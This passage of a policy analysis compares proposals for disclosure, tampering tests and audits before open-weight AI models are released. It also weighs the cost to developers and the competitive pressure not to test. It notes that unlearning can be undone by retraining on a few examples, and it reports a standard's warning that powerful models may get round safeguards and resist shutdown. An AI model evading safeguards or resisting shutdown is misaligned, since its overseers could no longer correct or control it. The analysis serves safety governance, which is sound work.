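Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors access before release, but ask for public documents only "alongside" the weights. These documents include a detailed model card, a technical report and evaluation data. They also want model cards to state whether a model reasons at length before answering, and whether the developer's safety monitoring covers that reasoning or only the final answer.

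Asking developers to publish these documents with the weights is a much weaker demand than asking for them earlier, because finding a mistake in them can no longer stop the release. The documents can still help businesses and defenders after the release.

A same-day requirement also affects what a developer does before release. A company that must publish tampering-test results alongside the weights has to run the tests first, knowing that others will read the results. DeepSeek faced no such pressure with V3.2. The effect depends on how specific the requirement is, since Thinking Machines could meet a vague request for safety results with the single sentence it published about Inkling's outside testers.

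The case for earlier publication is strongest for results that outsiders can check through hosted access. If a developer published its own scores when it opened hosted access, testers such as UK AISI and Fangcun could start by checking the results that seemed wrong. They couldn't check a tampering test without the weights, so auditors with fuller access would have to do that.

Auditors need that access to check whether a dangerous ability has really been removed, which is one of the options in DeepSeek's policy. Alibaba and Tencent have already released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking skills, according to Actualno. A tester using the API may see only that such a model fails at hacking tasks. Methods meant to make a model forget something often just hide it, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the best of these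 methods. An auditor could try this retraining before the release lets the public do the same.

### How the other proposals compare

Several other groups have proposed ways to assess or document models, though most are vague about when developers should disclose information. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, advised developers in 2023 to begin with staged and restricted access for the most advanced models. Its 2024 guidance on open models divides responsibility among developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and makers of applications. Tse and colleagues adopt this division because a developer's internal controls do not apply to the other groups. Under this division, a host could also ask for test results even when no law requires the developer to publish them.

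*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposed a tiered scheme in which how openly a developer releases a model would depend on a rigorous risk assessment and evidence of safety. Zhang's taxonomy of threat actors could supply the part of that assessment that considers who might misuse the model, since a result that is reassuring about a lone amateur may be worrying about a state laboratory.

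STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers how developers report their tests of a model, initially chemical and biological ones. Developers should explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. These details would have helped readers of Inkling's model card. But the standard applies to a developer's report on a model, so it can't help outsiders until the developer publishes that report.

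In its AI Safety Governance Framework, the Chinese standards committee TC260 asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues attribute these requests to version 2.0 in their text but cite version 3.0, from September 2026. Kimi K3's licence does not meet the last request because it has no list of prohibited uses. According to Actualno, version 3.0 was the first version to include a warning that the most powerful models may get round their safeguards and resist being shut down.

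| Proposal | For whom | What it calls for | When | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | DeepSeek | Tests without hosted filters; committee approval from L2; an internal record of the margin at L3 | Before the weights | Self-imposed |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework | Mainly developers of near-frontier open-weight models | Tampering tests; full access for auditors; model card, technical report and evaluation data | Tests and audits before the weights, documents with them | No |
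| Partnership on AI's guidance | Developers, adapters, hosts and application makers | Controls suited to each role; staged access for the most advanced models | Before and after release | No |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Developers, evaluators, standard-setters and policymakers | Risk assessment and evidence of safety | Before deciding how open to make a model | No |
| Zhang's taxonomy | Those who assess a release | Analysis of who might misuse the model | Before release | No |
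| STREAM | Developers | Details of chemical and biological tests, and their effect on decisions | In the report on a model | No |
| TC260's framework | Developers and open-source communities | Shared rules, warnings to users and prohibited uses | With the download | No |

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai sets no minimum number of days between disclosure and release, and press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention none. Those accounts also don't mention any promise to publish the licence or architecture early, and Tse and colleagues don't ask developers to do so. Yet both are among the easiest things to disclose. If Moonshot had announced Kimi K3's licence early, as Reflection did with Beam's, European companies could have started working out which EU duties applied, and large hosts would have known they needed an agreement.

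### Whether early disclosure helps rivals and attackers

Developers may worry that early disclosure gives away commercial secrets. For an open-weight model, disclosing the architecture two weeks before release gives rivals only a two-week head start on copying it, because they can read it from the released files anyway. Training data and methods are more sensitive because they may stay secret after release, but outsiders don't need all the details to judge what a model can do.

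Attackers might also learn something from early disclosure. They can infer from a score of 54 percent on a hacking test that the model will be worth downloading, but the score doesn't help them break into anything. Working exploits or detailed answers about pathogens would help them, so developers should keep these out of public reports. Hosted previews carry a more direct risk if the safeguards are as weak as Kimi K3's, though the developer can watch for misuse on its own servers.

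Announcing a powerful model could also encourage someone to steal its weights. If the developer will publish them in eleven days, the thief gains only eleven days of early access, which may not be worth the trouble. The danger is greater if the model fails its tests and the developer keeps it private. Anyone who proposes a long testing period therefore has to consider how well the developer protects its weights.

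Confidential disclosure to evaluators addresses most of these worries. Auditors can examine the weights, the training data and the hardest test questions while the public sees only a conclusion. But the public has to trust the auditors, and the terms of the review matter a lot. METR's review of gpt-oss, for example, needed OpenAI's approval. A better agreement would let the evaluator publish which version it tested, what access it had and whether the model crossed a threshold set in advance. The developer could check the text for secrets but would have no control over the verdict.

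### Whether fixed delays favour large companies

A mandatory delay costs some developers more than others. Z.ai could earn money from GLM-5.3 during its wait by selling access through its coding plan. A university or small company without a hosting business would earn nothing and might lose users to a competitor. If a rule required hosted access during the delay, that developer would also have to pay for servers.

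The cost of those servers depends on the model's size. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $65,000 for two weeks. A model that fits on a single accelerator would cost about $1,000. A small developer is likely to find the tests a heavier burden than the server cost, because it may not have specialists in biology or hacking, or software for malicious fine-tuning like the software OpenAI used.

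The usual reply is that a developer's duties should increase with the model's capability. Most open-weight models are far from the frontier, and Tse and colleagues would ask their developers for little beyond basic documentation. DeepSeek's levels work similarly. Under either scheme, a research group that adapts a small model to a neglected language would have little extra to do.

The difficulty is that someone has to measure the capability first. Size and training compute can be easy to look up, but they can mislead. GLM-5.3, for example, is no larger than its much less dangerous predecessor. A cheap first round of standard tests would be enough for most models, and only those with high scores would need tampering tests and an audit. To be reliable, the first round would have to test a version of the model with its refusals removed, since refusals can hide what a model can do, as they did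 with gpt-oss. Public funding for testers could help small developers with the cost, since the public also benefits from the results.

A delay that depends on test results is fairer than a fixed one. Developers could release a harmless model as soon as testing finished, but would hold back a worrying one until the problem was resolved. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by a fixed two weeks.

### Whether a developer gains by ignoring the norm

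The most serious objection is that a careful developer loses users to a careless one. Suppose DeepSeek holds back an L2 model for a month of tests and a competitor publishes a stronger one without testing it. The competitor wins the early users, and attackers can use its model anyway. Under DeepSeek's own rules, its model then drops to L1, and the company can publish it with fewer checks than it had planned.

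DeepSeek's system limits what the company can lose in this way, because DeepSeek never has to stay far behind its least careful competitor for long. This also limits how much safety the policy can provide by itself. The L3 rule is somewhat harder for such a competitor to weaken, because it compares models with the global frontier rather than with the best open-weight model. But if closed developers release something better a few months later, a model that DeepSeek withheld at L3 can become an L2 model without any change to its weights.

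Developers may gain less from ignoring the norm than it seems. Moonshot, Z.ai and Reflection each waited eleven days between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and users were still eager to get the weights. Some leading closed developers have also slowed down. According to Liu, Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. A developer that waits a few weeks for tests therefore does not necessarily fall behind its competitors.

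Hosts can also make skipping the tests less profitable. Large cloud companies could refuse to offer a new model until they had seen the test results, and platforms such as Hugging Face could require a completed safety report before listing it. A developer could still share the files elsewhere, but it would lose much of its audience and, where the licence demands a share of hosting income, some of its revenue. Smaller hosts might still offer the model, as they can with Kimi K3.

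A legal duty would do more to protect careful developers from careless ones, at least among companies that want to do business in the country imposing it. Until there is one, developers can abandon their policies, so Liu doubts that they will keep such promises once safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek has not yet named a model that it withheld under the new policy. If it does, outsiders will learn more from the level it assigned the model and the tests behind that decision than from the policy itself.
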